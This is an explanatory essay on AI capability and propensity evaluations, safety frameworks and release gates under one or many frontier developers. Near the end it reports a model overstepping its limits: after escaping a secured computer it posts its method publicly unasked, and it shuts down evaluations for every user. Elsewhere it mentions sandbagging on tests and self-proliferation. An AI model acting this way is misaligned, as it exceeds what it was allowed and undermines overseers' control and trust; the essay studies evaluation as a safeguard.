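# Dangerous-capability and propensity evaluations as shared infrastructure for governing many AI developers

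## What the tests measure, and what it means for one developer or many to lead

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. A propensity evaluation tests how often a model behaves in an unwanted way. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, run both before they release a model. Some outside organisations and government bodies run them too. The results bear on whether a company should release a model, to whom, and with what protections. Much of this testing began as a way for one company to judge its own model. Several companies now sell competing models of similar strength, so it matters whether the same tests can work for all of them.

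One capability test is a hacking exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers give the model its first foothold in the network and count how many steps it completes. The exercise doesn't measure whether the model would attack a company of its own accord.

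*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests propensity. The researchers let AI agents run commands on a computer and had malicious users ask them for help with tasks such as large-scale fraud or developing a bioweapon. The tests measured whether the agents complied.

A judgment about risk needs both capability and propensity results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (pursues ends its developers did not intend). A model's inclinations hardly matter for a harm it can't cause, but if it can cause the harm, the risk depends heavily on how it behaves and how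 well the developer guards it. Evaluators who looked only at capability would reject any model good enough at security work to be useful to defenders. If they looked only at propensity, they would approve a model even if somebody could remove its good behaviour. AISI notes that people who hold a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

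The two results also call for different responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that a developer whose model is very capable at hacking or biology might train it to decline certain requests from the general public. If the model lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer might disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

Researchers understand how to measure capabilities better than propensities. The standard approach for capabilities comes from item response theory, the theory behind school exams. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), so its chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and always rises with ability. More of a propensity isn't always better, because a model can be too cautious or too reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*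 (2026) therefore proposes a "bilogistic" formula, in which a model does well on an item when its propensity lies between a lower and an upper bound. The ordinary capability formula is a special case. The first trial covered four traits, among them introversion and a preference for red over blue, so it was far from measuring a tendency to sabotage.

### The harms and the test formats

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities in 2023, including persuasion and political strategy. Industry practice has settled on a shorter list. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, companies typically test whether a model can

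- help someone make or deliver chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,
- automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or
- carry out AI research and development by itself.

Some also test for abilities that would let a model deceive people and undermine their control over it. AI research is on the list because a model that can build other AI systems can build dangerous ones, or help people build them faster. One feared form of losing control is what Shevlane and colleagues call self-proliferation, where a model gets out of its local environment, earns money, and buys computing power to run more AI systems.

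Question sets are the cheapest format. LAB-Bench covers practical tasks in biology research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers knowledge that might help someone plan a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A computer can run and mark these tests quickly, and the results make models easy to compare. But a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may not be able to guide a novice through it, and a question set is no longer useful once all the leading models score near the top.

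Agent tasks, which give the model tools, a goal and a budget, are closer to real use. AISI's comparison used 70 short cyber tasks, including 18 within reach of a technical person with little security experience and eight aimed at people with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short chunk of text, often part of a word). On the longer simulated networks, the limit was 100 million tokens. Those networks have no active defenders, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

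Uplift studies test how much a model helps people complete a task. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives an example from biology in which one group has an AI model, a control group has only web search, and both try to complete steps of a protocol for making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. The web-search baseline matters because a model that only repeats what a search would have turned up adds nothing. Of all the formats, this is probably the closest to measuring what a government wants to know, but it is slow and requires human volunteers.

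Testers usually measure propensities with behavioural scenarios, putting the model in a situation where it could misbehave and watching what it does. Asking the model what it would do is much less informative. As Shevlane and colleagues pointed out, a model's claim that it has no objection to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. Testers therefore need many varied and convincing scenarios. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

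Developers rarely run every test on every model. According to the Forum, a company can start by comparing a new model with an older one that it judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, it may not need further tests. Otherwise, testers check for particular skills that experts think a novice lacks and would need to make a weapon, and they may then simulate large parts of an attack. Tests run before the developer adds safeguards show the most the model could do, while tests run afterwards show how much of that a user can still access. Readers of a published score therefore need to know whether the safeguards were in place.

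### One leader or several

The contrast between unipolar and multipolar worlds came into this field largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton". His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that everyone had adopted and that enforced itself. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race, but if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. Bostrom contrasted this with a "multipolar world", in which opposing agencies have significant powers, and thought a decisive lead in AI was one plausible way for such a world to become a singleton.

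"Unipolar" and "multipolar" mean something weaker when applied to AI developers. A situation is unipolar when one developer or system is far ahead of all others, and multipolar when several are close enough to matter. A company could be two years ahead of everyone and still answer to courts, customers and a government, so a unipolar industry is not necessarily a singleton. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum from one centrally controlled superintelligence to a diverse network of people and AI agents, with cases such as a handful of nationalised AI projects in between.

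The industry's position on that spectrum depends on the date and the measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The leading companies were close together in Epoch AI's scores from May 2026. OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's and Anthropic's about 156 to 157, and Meta's 155, with overlapping margins of error.

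Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail these companies' models. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had reached a level that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. Raschka adds that the true gaps may be wider, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

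The gap looks larger in hacking than it does overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had measured four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap grew again in the autumn. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the best closed American models. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work when it came out. So an industry with many developers near the lead in general ability can have fewer near the lead in one dangerous skill.

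The same lag in months can also reflect very different gaps in ability. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in cyber ability from two closed models, and a four-month lag that spans such a jump hides a much larger difference in what the models can do. Still, when the lag is only a few months, other developers may soon face the same decisions about a dangerous ability as the leading company. Once someone releases the weights of such a model, there is no real limit on how many people can run it without supervision.

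### From a proposal to public commitments

In May 2023 this kind of testing was mostly a plan. Shevlane and colleagues, a group of 21 that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that developers test for extreme risks throughout a model's life and use the results to guide decisions about training, release and security. In early trials, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Within the year the proposal became company policy, as Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework. Both are safety frameworks, which are published policies on which protections a developer should apply for which test results. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini models in five areas, from persuasion to weapons.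 Governments were also building their own testing capacity, and AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023.

Companies moved from separate policies to a joint promise on 21 May 2024, when sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, which later made GLM-5.2. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, shows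 that many companies later published frameworks, including Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Naver. Governments also made promises at Seoul. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 nations and the EU agreed to work together on identifying thresholds for severe risk, and ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate more closely, including through a network of AI safety institutes.

### What "shared infrastructure" means

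Shevlane and colleagues described model evaluation as governance infrastructure and compared it with the tools that regulators of food, drugs, cars and airliners use to assess new products. Several developers can share this infrastructure, most basically by using common methods. If they use the same tasks, tools and token budgets, a score at one company means roughly the same as it would at another. Common thresholds would link a given level of ability to stronger protections, whoever built the model.

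Reporting rules determine who learns of a result and when. Sharing results is awkward between competitors because a dangerous-capability score reveals how capable a model is. Shevlane and colleagues sketched a scheme in which developers would warn each other promptly about unexpected misbehaviour, but would report dangerous capabilities only when a model passed some high threshold, and would withhold the details until the model's release. The last part of the shared infrastructure is the organisations that test models from more than one company.

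Parts of this shared infrastructure exist. AISI ran the same cyber tasks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), so it could state that one company's model performed like another's from four months earlier. There is much less agreement on other parts. The Frontier Model Forum found that evaluations differed substantially in method, purpose and even terminology. In September 2026, evaluators told NPR that there were still no standards for how they work with the companies they assess or what their reports must include.

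## The argument that evaluation is useful whether one developer leads or many compete

Nobody knows whether AI development will remain a contest between several companies or end with one of them far ahead. Some safety work might pay off either way, and evaluation looks like a good candidate. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. A test examines a system, so the method doesn't depend on how many companies are building systems.
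2. Every strategy for dealing with dangerous AI requires someone to know what the systems can do and tend to do.
3. The same result can feed one company's release decision, a threshold that several companies share, or a regulator's test.

So evaluation is useful however many developers there are.

This argument has no standard statement, so this section reconstructs it from how companies, governments and researchers use evaluations. The closest published argument is in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which asks whether the West should merge its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively answers no, because a single project would concentrate too much power. Because it is unsure, it favours work that is "robustly good, whether there are one or multiple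 AGI projects". Its two examples are better information security and ways to prevent AI systems from having secret loyalties. It doesn't list evaluation, although checking a model for secret loyalties would take something very like a propensity evaluation.

### How well the premises hold up

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that governance needs tools for judging whether a particular system poses extreme risks. Because such tools test the system itself, a hacking exercise like AISI's runs the same way however many companies are developing AI.

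Shared benchmarks also seem to persist when many developers compete. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that more organisations were making models and more researchers were making benchmarks, while a few central actors still had most of the influence over benchmarks. That concentration may have been falling by about 14% a year, but the data were also consistent with no change. The finding concerns benchmarks in general, and companies could agree on how to measure ordinary abilities without agreeing on how to measure dangerous ones.

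A model's abilities depend partly on what surrounds it, which complicates this argument. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of a model that uses later models as tools. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that developers re-test models already in use whenever new techniques appear that improve performance from outside the model. A sole developer that controlled all access could keep a fairly complete list of the tools its model runs with. Nobody could keep such a list if many companies and hobbyists were building tools, so a test result probably goes out of date faster when there are many developers, even though the test method is the same.

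The claim that every strategy needs this knowledge is nearly right. METR argues that it is hard to predict when or how people might lose control of AI, and that once the danger is obvious, events could move too fast for people to respond. The world therefore needs early warnings and ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce the risk. This reasoning applies whether there is one developer or many.

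Plans that otherwise have little in common also rely on testing. In the "Bumpers" approach that Anthropic has described, a company looks for warning signs of misalignment, goes back to an earlier step if it finds substantial ones, and repeats this until the signs stop appearing. A company could do this even if it had no competitors. Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, worry instead about several developers failing to coordinate and building misaligned AI that people can't stop. They write that avoiding this calls for "well-deliberated and respected assessments" of what systems can do. The assessments have to be respected because several parties must believe them. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, cite a survey in which AI governance experts ranked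 risk assessment before release and dangerous-capability evaluations highest among fifty possible policies.

But some strategies hardly need such tests. A government that wanted to slow all AI development could cap the computing power used for training without knowing what any model can do. Evaluations would still help it judge whether the cap was working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that evaluations measure progress in capabilities more directly than limits on computing power do. The premise would be safer with "almost every strategy" in place of "every strategy".

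The third premise, that one result has many uses, has the most support. Shevlane and colleagues already wanted the same results to guide training, release and security. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a rule of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. A company can adopt such a rule voluntarily, and a regulator could impose it on every developer. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a scheme in which developers coordinate a pause when a model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation.

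Rival states could also use the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that testing another country's systems could build trust that everyone is keeping an agreement to move slowly, if each side can verify that the tests were genuine. Sharing the tests themselves is harder because, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out, evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons involve sensitive security information that could leak to the other side.

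The weak point in this premise is the word "can", because a result that can inform a decision may not be used. Most of the objections to the argument start from that possibility.

### Research that does depend on the number of developers

A test of hacking ability is useful even if there is only one developer, whereas research on bargaining between AI systems is valuable to the extent that there are several parties with different aims. Bargaining research is part of cooperative AI, a field that *Multipolar AI is Underrated* includes among its building blocks for a world with many powerful actors. One idea in the essay is to let AI agents read each other's source code. An agent that can verify how another will respond to an offer may cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise have prevented a deal. If one organisation ran every powerful system, it could set all their aims itself and there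 would be much less to bargain about.

In other work, advice that is good if one actor dominates can be bad if several compete. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that a single superintelligent AI, rather than several, will shape the future. (They count AI systems, whereas most of the governance debate counts companies.) They think several would probably be safer. If each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a single winner gives humanity a 10% chance of a friendly superintelligence, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side. They admit that long wars between the systems could reverse this judgment.

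Their model has three main quantities: the time the first system needs to prepare an attack (AT), the time the second needs to prepare a defence (DT), and how far the second lags behind the first (LT). The first system wins outright if AT < LT + DT. In one example, the average lag is 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3. The defender is usually ready by time 18, well before the attack, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. If the lag is 60 and an attack takes 6, a single winner is almost certain.

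All their recommendations aim to make several surviving systems more likely. They say that a reader who thinks a single system would be safer can reverse each recommendation, and that one who thinks polarity doesn't affect safety may have little use for them. Both of these readers, as well as one who favors several systems, would want to know whether an AI model can break into a computer network. A cyber evaluation could even help them estimate the attack time in the paper's model.

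### When rivals change what a result leads to

Two companies can get the same score on the same test and respond differently, possibly because they face different numbers of competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, used to set out which protections each level of ability required, and it committed the company to pause if they weren't ready in time. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the version of 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause and turned some of the stronger protections into recommendations for the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors didn't have similar protections. Under version 3.0, it starts lower and adopts stronger protections only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

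Suppose a new Anthropic model is measured as crossing a threshold for which the industry-wide list recommends stronger security. If Anthropic is well ahead, the policy points towards adopting the stronger security. If three rivals are level with Anthropic and none of them has adopted it, the policy lets Anthropic go without it, given the same measurement.

This dependence on rivals had precedents. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Participants in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that the Carnegie Endowment's report on if-then commitments had also recommended an "escape clause". The clause would release a company from its promises if someone who ignored them was close to building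 more capable models.

The old policy also distorted measurement by giving Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly protections or even a pause. A sole leader would have some of the same incentive, but a pause costs a developer more when competitors are ready to take its customers.

The best reply is that some consequences of evaluation don't depend on rivals. Anthropic still commits to keep at least its existing protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, and it promises a report on overall risk every three to six months. A policy that depends partly on what rivals do also makes comparable tests more necessary, because without measuring several companies' models in the same way, nobody can tell whether Anthropic has a clear lead or whether its rivals' models have reached the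 same dangerous level.

The reply is good on information but weaker on safety. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could publish a report of unacceptably high risk and release the model anyway, so the public would know more about the risk without being better protected from it. Williams and Freund expect such a report to cause much less reaction than a pause would.

### One leader with nobody to check it

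A developer with no rivals may also have no one to answer to. Forethought warns that a single Western project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Such a project could also more easily build secret loyalties into its models undetected. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that one organisation typically puts less into red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) than a whole ecosystem would. An AI system trying to deceive its developers would then have fewer people to fool.

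A sole leader would also be under less pressure to sell its best models and could keep them for its own use, so outsiders might not know there was anything to test. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told 80,000 Hours that the gap between what companies have internally and what anyone has meaningfully overseen shouldn't become arbitrarily large. When several companies compete for customers, they have at least a commercial reason to release strong models, which outsiders can then examine.

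When one developer leads, evaluators also have no comparable model from another company, so it's hard to tell whether a strange score comes from the model or the test. This problem is fairly minor, because uplift studies and comparisons with the developer's own earlier models don't require a rival's model. A bigger problem is that nobody finds out whether another company could have built an equally capable model that behaves better.

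A government can compel testing whether there is one company or ten, and one is easier to watch. Having many developers also creates a coordination problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside organisations that were testing for large-scale risks in September 2023. If ten developers each dealt separately with all six, there would be 60 relationships to manage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose that everyone go through a single consortium, which would reduce the number to 16. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

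Forethought sketches a single project that would only carry out initial training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. It questions whether such limits would last, because limits set by policy would be easier to abandon than those imposed by competition, which companies must respond to in order to survive. Testing under one leader could therefore be better organised than testing under many, or there could be no testing that outsiders trust. A lot depends on whether the government secures access while it can still insist on it.

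### Different dangers, different tests

Even if evaluation is always useful, which evaluations are most useful may change. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, Barnes said that METR cares about whichever evaluation is most "load-bearing" for the belief that AI systems are safe. At the time that meant capability tests, but later it might mean tests of alignment or of control (whether safeguards hold even if a model tries to get round them). Barnes was talking about changes in the models, but changes in the industry could also shift priorities.

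If one developer leads, tests of a model's autonomy and its ability to do AI research become more urgent. Forethought is very concerned that AI which can improve itself could give the leading project a decisive advantage. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Rivals might never catch up with a sole leader that had such a model. If there are many developers, misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and interactions between different companies' systems matter more. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists widespread access to AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattack tools among the risks of a multipolar world. A team that had spent years measuring how much a chatbot helps novices make weapons would have prepared for the wrong problem if the only dangerous model stayed inside one company.

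Most of the team's work would still be useful, though. Hacking skill matters both when criminals can buy access to a model and when a model might break out of its developer's computers. A model that is good at AI research could help a leading developer pull away or a trailing one catch up. An evaluator can therefore build a broad set of tests and adjust the effort spent on each as the industry changes.

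This reply doesn't cover "structural risks", which Shevlane and colleagues left out of their proposal. These risks depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, and testing a model reveals less about them. Some of the largest differences between a world with one leading developer and a world with many are structural, such as how concentrated power becomes or how hard companies race. The argument is therefore stronger for dangers that come from the model itself than for those that come from the number of developers.

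### Tests that change no decision

Evaluations take money and skilled people away from other work. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker has it. If a company would release its model whatever the test showed, the result has no value for that decision, however accurate it is.

People disagree about how much effort has been wasted this way. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic guessed that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had moved into plans based on evaluations and conditional commitments. The critic would have preferred more effort to slow AI development directly. Others thought the estimate was exaggerated. Someone who hires for METR replied that only two or three of its staff had come from full-time jobs in technical AI safety, and another participant answered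 with a long list of employees who had been in the field for years. More tellingly, an earlier defender of the policies conceded that the case for them had depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which the defender now thought extremely unlikely. The defender said that the new policy relied on transparency instead.

Tests can also be too easy to show that a model is dangerous. Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that most evaluations used tasks much easier than anything a model would have to do to pose a catastrophic risk. Failure on an easy test is reassuring, but a pass gives decision-makers little information about the risk. Carnegie therefore proposed pairing each "tripwire", an ability that should trigger stronger protections, with a "limit eval", the hardest test of that ability that anyone could in principle run and use for a key decision.

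Evaluation can be useful even if a developer ignores its own results, because a regulator might write a rule based on them or another company might avoid a training method that went wrong. This is the best answer to the charge of waste, and Williams and Freund offer some evidence for it. They report that 11 other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws make the pessimism about regulation look overdone, although a legal duty to report risks is far weaker than a duty to pause. METR's reply in the online discussion was that if governments become much more willing to act, they will need people who already know how to measure the danger. This may well be right, but it depends on future politics.

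The number of developers also affects who pays. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats evaluation as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped fund it. Competing companies can each wait for another to develop a good test, whereas a sole leader would have nobody to wait for. More tests aren't always better, though. Shevlane and colleagues warned that companies could trust results too much and release risky models as a result, and that test materials could help others build dangerous ones.

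### A narrower claim

Measuring what AI systems can do and tend to do is useful whether one developer leads or many compete. Almost every governance plan needs these measurements, and most of the methods work in both situations. How much a result improves safety depends on who is willing and able to act on it. When many developers compete, enough of them have to accept similar consequences for the same result. If one leads, somebody outside the company has to be able to demand the test and enforce a response. A government unsure which situation it will face could safely invest now in skilled evaluators and in tests for abilities that are dangerous in both, such as hacking. It would still have to secure access to the models and decide what happens when a model fails a test.

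## How a test result decides a release, at one developer and at several

A release gate is a rule that nobody may release or use a model until someone has judged a test result acceptable. Written out in full, a gate has six steps:

1. The developer works out, usually with outside experts, how a model could contribute to severe harm. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree might use it to make a known biological weapon.
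2. Testers turn the scenario into tasks that stand in for the real thing, such as writing a laboratory protocol for a virus that scientists have already described in print.
3. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its safety framework requires stronger protections.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and tests whether they hold.
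5. Someone with authority decides whether to release the model, and to whom.
6. The developer tests again when the model changes, when people build better tools around it, or when somebody finds a way past the protections.

An if-then commitment specifies which protections a threshold triggers before anyone knows the test result. This makes it harder for a company to justify a release to itself once the model is finished and customers are waiting. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR review of 12 published policies, of which nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Frameworks also differ in what they require when a model reaches a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some list the protections required for a given ability, while others call for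 a second assessment of the risk that remains with protections in place.

Many of these commitments are vague and thinly justified. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks that is acceptable for now, because there are no AI-assisted weapons attacks to study and risk management as mature as the nuclear industry's could take decades to develop. He wants companies to adopt rough rules early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want much more before anyone treats a test as evidence of safety. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, and halt development if they couldn't justify them. Karnofsky's approach puts rules in place sooner. But a company can only improve a rule after noticing that it has failed, and if a test misses a danger,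 that may not happen until somebody gets hurt.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A "rule-out" test is a task that any model with the dangerous ability could do, so a model that fails it probably lacks the ability. A "rule-in" test is a task that only a model with the dangerous ability could do, so a model that passes it has the ability. Textbook questions about viruses can at best rule the ability out, because right answers don't prove practical skill.

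Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model's failure on a test can rule out a harm only if the evaluators have thought of every route to that harm, the real attack can't be done without the tested task, and the testers have got the model's best performance out of it. They think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can consult experts who know what an attacker knows, and can test a version of the model without safety training, which the public never gets. The assumptions are much harder to defend for an AI system acting on its own, because it might find a route that no human would think of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

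As models improve, they pass the rule-out tests, and developers have to rely on evidence that is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, reports that the model solved all 35 challenges from a public hacking benchmark on each of ten attempts. It did so well on Anthropic's most objective tests that the company had to rely on trends across models and on reports from its own staff, which it called inherently subjective.

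The same document shows how a developer argues that a model is still below a threshold. Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns weapons far worse than any past pandemic. In one trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical flaws, whereas experts could consistently produce largely workable plans. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. The trial is reasonable evidence for that conclusion, but its result depends on who took part and how well they used the model.

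### What a pass is worth

A test result changes the estimated probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of similar models have the capability, and that the test detects it in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. A positive result then raises the probability from 20% to about 67%, and a negative result lowers it to about 5%.

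Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous. The test catches 160 of them and misses 40. Of the 800 harmless models, 80 set off a false alarm and 720 pass. So 760 models pass in total, and 40 of those are dangerous, which is 5.3%. In general, if p is the chance of danger before the test, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance of danger after a pass is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

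An alarm is far from proof, too. The test flags 240 models, and a third of them are harmless.

If the test detects only 40% of dangerous models, 120 dangerous models pass along with the 720 harmless ones. The chance that a passed model is dangerous is then 14.3%, not far below the 20% before testing, yet a developer could describe both tests in the same words in a press release.

Detection can fall this far for ordinary reasons. Outside testers who gave Mythos Preview AI research tasks were severely short of time. In hacking tests, the model's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. Anthropic also found that its graders had marked some correct answers to the public hacking benchmark as wrong, and it admitted discovering oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

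### The same gate at five developers

A test that is good enough for one developer may be too weak for an industry. Suppose that five developers each run the 80% test on their own model, and that all five models pass. If the models and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is dangerous is 1 − (1 − 0.053)^5, or about 24%. With the 40% test it is about 54%. Each company can truthfully say that its own model is probably safe, but the public is exposed to all five. To bring the chance for five developers back down to 5.3%, each test would have to detect about 96% of dangerous models.

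Assuming independence is optimistic, because developers train their models in similar ways and often reach the same ability within months of each other, so several may have a dangerous model at once. Their tests are also similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) draws on results that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all reported from CyScenarioBench, a hacking test built by the company Irregular. According to a note in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, each company's scores come from different tasks. A faulty task is therefore less likely to affect every company's scores, but they could all still be misleading if Irregular has overlooked a whole way of attacking a network.

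In an extreme case, all five models have the same dangerous ability, and each test still has a 20% chance of missing it. The developers could use five separate tests that err independently, or they could share one test that misses the ability either in every model or in none.

| If all five models are dangerous | Five separate tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that pass | 1 | 1 |
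| Chance that at least one passes | 67% | 20% |
| Chance that all five pass | 0.03% | 20% |

If an attacker needs only one dangerous model, a shared test is better than separate tests, because it makes it less likely that any dangerous model will be released. But if the shared test fails, every company releases a dangerous model at about the same time, each citing the others' results as confirmation, and no developer has a reason to recheck its model.

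Separate tests also give an earlier warning. With five of them, the chance that at least one developer detects the ability is 99.97%, against 80% with a shared test. The developer that finds it could warn the other four, whose own tests may have missed it. This advantage disappears if developers keep dangerous results to themselves. It is probably best to require every developer to run a common test, and to have each developer and outside evaluator add different tests and report what they find.

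### Use inside the company

A gate on public release does not cover the weeks or months when a company's own staff are already using the model. During that time the model could damage the company's systems, be stolen, or speed up work on a more capable successor.

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. Staff had been able to use earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked good. This time Anthropic was worried enough about the model's abilities to require 24 hours of testing before internal use. A team ran about a dozen kinds of check, including one for whether the model would steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened access.

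The gate did not catch the worst behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one exercise, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user.

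Anthropic explained that the automated tests couldn't imitate very long working sessions well, that few people had access during the 24 hours, and that the short deadline drew attention to blatant failures. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch in any test of ordinary size. Anthropic's full behavioural audit puts each model through 2,300 simulated sessions. If a behaviour occurs in one session out of 10,000, it has only about a one in five chance of appearing in an audit of that size.

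When there are several developers, each uses its models internally before release, and its rivals may not know that those models exist. A common rule that applied only to public releases would not cover any of this internal use.

### Mythos Preview: a gate run with a lead

Anthropic's tests before the April announcement showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a test that used the same flaws but lacked some of the browser's defences. In outside tests, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network but failed on a simulated industrial one. It found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

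On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision, although it resembles an if-then commitment. Anterola and colleagues point out that the policy has no threshold for cyber ability. An earlier version had left open whether to add one, and version 3.0 dropped the question. The best-known decision to hold back a model was therefore discretionary, and another company with the same results would have had only Anthropic's example to follow.

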